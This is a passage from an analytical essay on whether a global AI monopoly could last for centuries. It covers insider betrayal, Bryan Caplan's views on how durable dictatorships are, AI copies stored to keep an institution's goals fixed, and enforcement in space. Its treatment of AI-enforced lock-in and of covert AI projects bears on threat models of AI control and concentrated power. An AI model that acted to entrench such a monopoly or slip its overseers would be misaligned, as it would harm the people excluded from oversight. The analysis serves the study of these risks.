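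Insiders could also undermine enforcement. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. At one point the FBI had him study who the mole might be. An inspector who wanted to help a covert AI project would know where the searches were weakest. A faction inside the monopolist's own government could instead seize the world's most capable AI directly.

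These risks add to the risk from outsiders. If each year covert projects had only a 0.01% chance of succeeding but the institution had a 0.5% chance of collapsing, the monopoly would have about a 60% chance of lasting a century. Better detection of hidden data centers would barely change that.

### Caplan on rulers who lose interest

The people in charge might stop wanting the monopoly. The United States abandoned its AI Diffusion Rule within months of a change of president. Caplan argues that a similar change, over a longer period, ended the most extreme dictatorships of the twentieth century.

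Caplan disputes the common view that Soviet and Maoist rule ended because it did not work. Both governments were most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. Reform came later, when conditions were better, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and he sees no sign that Hitler faced serious opposition at home.

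Caplan thinks contact with the outside world did much to change the successors' minds. Senior officials travelled abroad, saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting off contact, but it would then stop learning from others and fall behind, until its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its leaders would have no other country to compare it with and it could stagnate without being overthrown by a rival.

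He estimated a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admitted that these figures involve guesswork. The 25% estimate implies that, once established, the government would have a yearly risk of falling of no more than about 0.14%, or 1 in 720.

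An AI monopoly would differ from the totalitarian regimes Caplan describes. It might leave other countries with their own governments and restrict only their AI. If its AI made the monopolist rich, officials who travelled would see poorer societies rather than richer ones, and might value the monopoly more. Caplan also notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which control less of their citizens' lives and often give them reasonable prosperity, have been much more durable than totalitarian ones.

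But a new generation could give up the monopoly for other reasons, such as its cost, or guilt about keeping useful technology from everyone else. The monopolist also could not safely stagnate while outsiders kept improving their algorithms. And because people in repressive systems are afraid to report bad news, the monopolist's leaders might be the last to learn that a search had failed. They might also ignore the warnings they did get, as Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

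Caplan thought better surveillance would not solve the problem of succession, because the dictatorships already controlled their populations well and the danger came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He thought brain scans, genetic screening or drugs that extended a leader's life could do more to keep such a regime in place.

In a reply to Bostrom, Caplan wrote that modern communications make it very unlikely that the first country with advanced AI or nanotechnology could keep it to itself long enough to reshape world politics. Leading AI systems have since come to depend on chips from a handful of factories, and those factories are much harder to copy than ideas. His doubt still applies to algorithms and stolen models.

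### Could AI keep an institution's goals fixed?

An AI system does not age, so it could remove the need for human successors. The stored copies of a trusted system in *AGI and Lock-in* would serve this purpose. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay from a research group that studies AI's long-term effects, describes an institution that would train an AI to understand and enforce a written constitution, give it the power to do so, and store copies in several places. As later versions learned and changed, the institution would reload the original to check that they still followed the same goals.

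If this worked, it would answer much of Caplan's argument, and the monopoly might be the nearly perfect kind whose risk stays close to zero. One difficulty is that nobody knows how such an AI would store its goals. If those goals formed a separate part of the system, its owners could protect that part while the rest learned. Humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits and intuitions, which experience can change. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that an AI might be similar, so it relies on restarting the AI from a stored copy.

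A restarted copy would have the right goals but old knowledge. An original made in 2035 might not understand a type of computer invented in 2135, so it could approve a successor that was enforcing the rules badly. A compute threshold fixed permanently in the constitution would eventually become useless as algorithms improved, but if the AI could reinterpret the rule, its interpretations could drift over the centuries.

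Some people who take lock-in seriously admit the argument is incomplete. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* defends the possibility that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but calls its main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours points out in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. An AI monopoly could perhaps allow more social change than such a regime, as long as the change never reached the people or machines that ran enforcement.

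### Expansion into space

Enforcing a monopoly for centuries would probably require monitoring people or machines beyond Earth. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already opens stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits from other member states, but only "on a basis of reciprocity", and a monopolist would not want to open its own stations in return. That rule does not cover stations in open space.

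At first, the monopolist could stop a space project before it left Earth. This would become harder once factories on the Moon could build and launch equipment, because leaving the Moon takes only about a twentieth of the energy per kilogram that leaving Earth does. Distance would also slow any response on Mars. Good opportunities to fly there come about every 26 months, and the trip usually takes more than half a year. If the monopolist missed one opportunity, a covert project on Mars could finish seven 100-day training runs before the next, so the monopolist would need inspectors and forces there in advance.

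A central authority could not directly enforce the monopoly around other stars. Light takes about 4.25 years to travel from the nearest star, so news of a violation and an order to stop it would take about 8.5 years in total. Every settlement would need its own local system that kept enforcing the monopoly without supervision.

The number of places to watch would also grow. If settlers spread twice as far, the volume of space within their reach would be eight times as large. With 1,000 settlements, each with a yearly failure risk of 1 in 9,500, the chance of at least one failing in any given year would be about 10%, and the chance of none failing for a century would be 0.003%.

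A monopolist that only wanted to stay ahead might tolerate a failure of enforcement in a distant settlement, since a rival there would need years to reach it. But the rival could use those years to build its own industry without interference. To prevent that, the monopolist could send copies of its own AI with every ship, or it could ban settlement, which would mean giving up the energy and materials in space. A ban would have to last as long as the monopoly, and it would fail if even one ship escaped.
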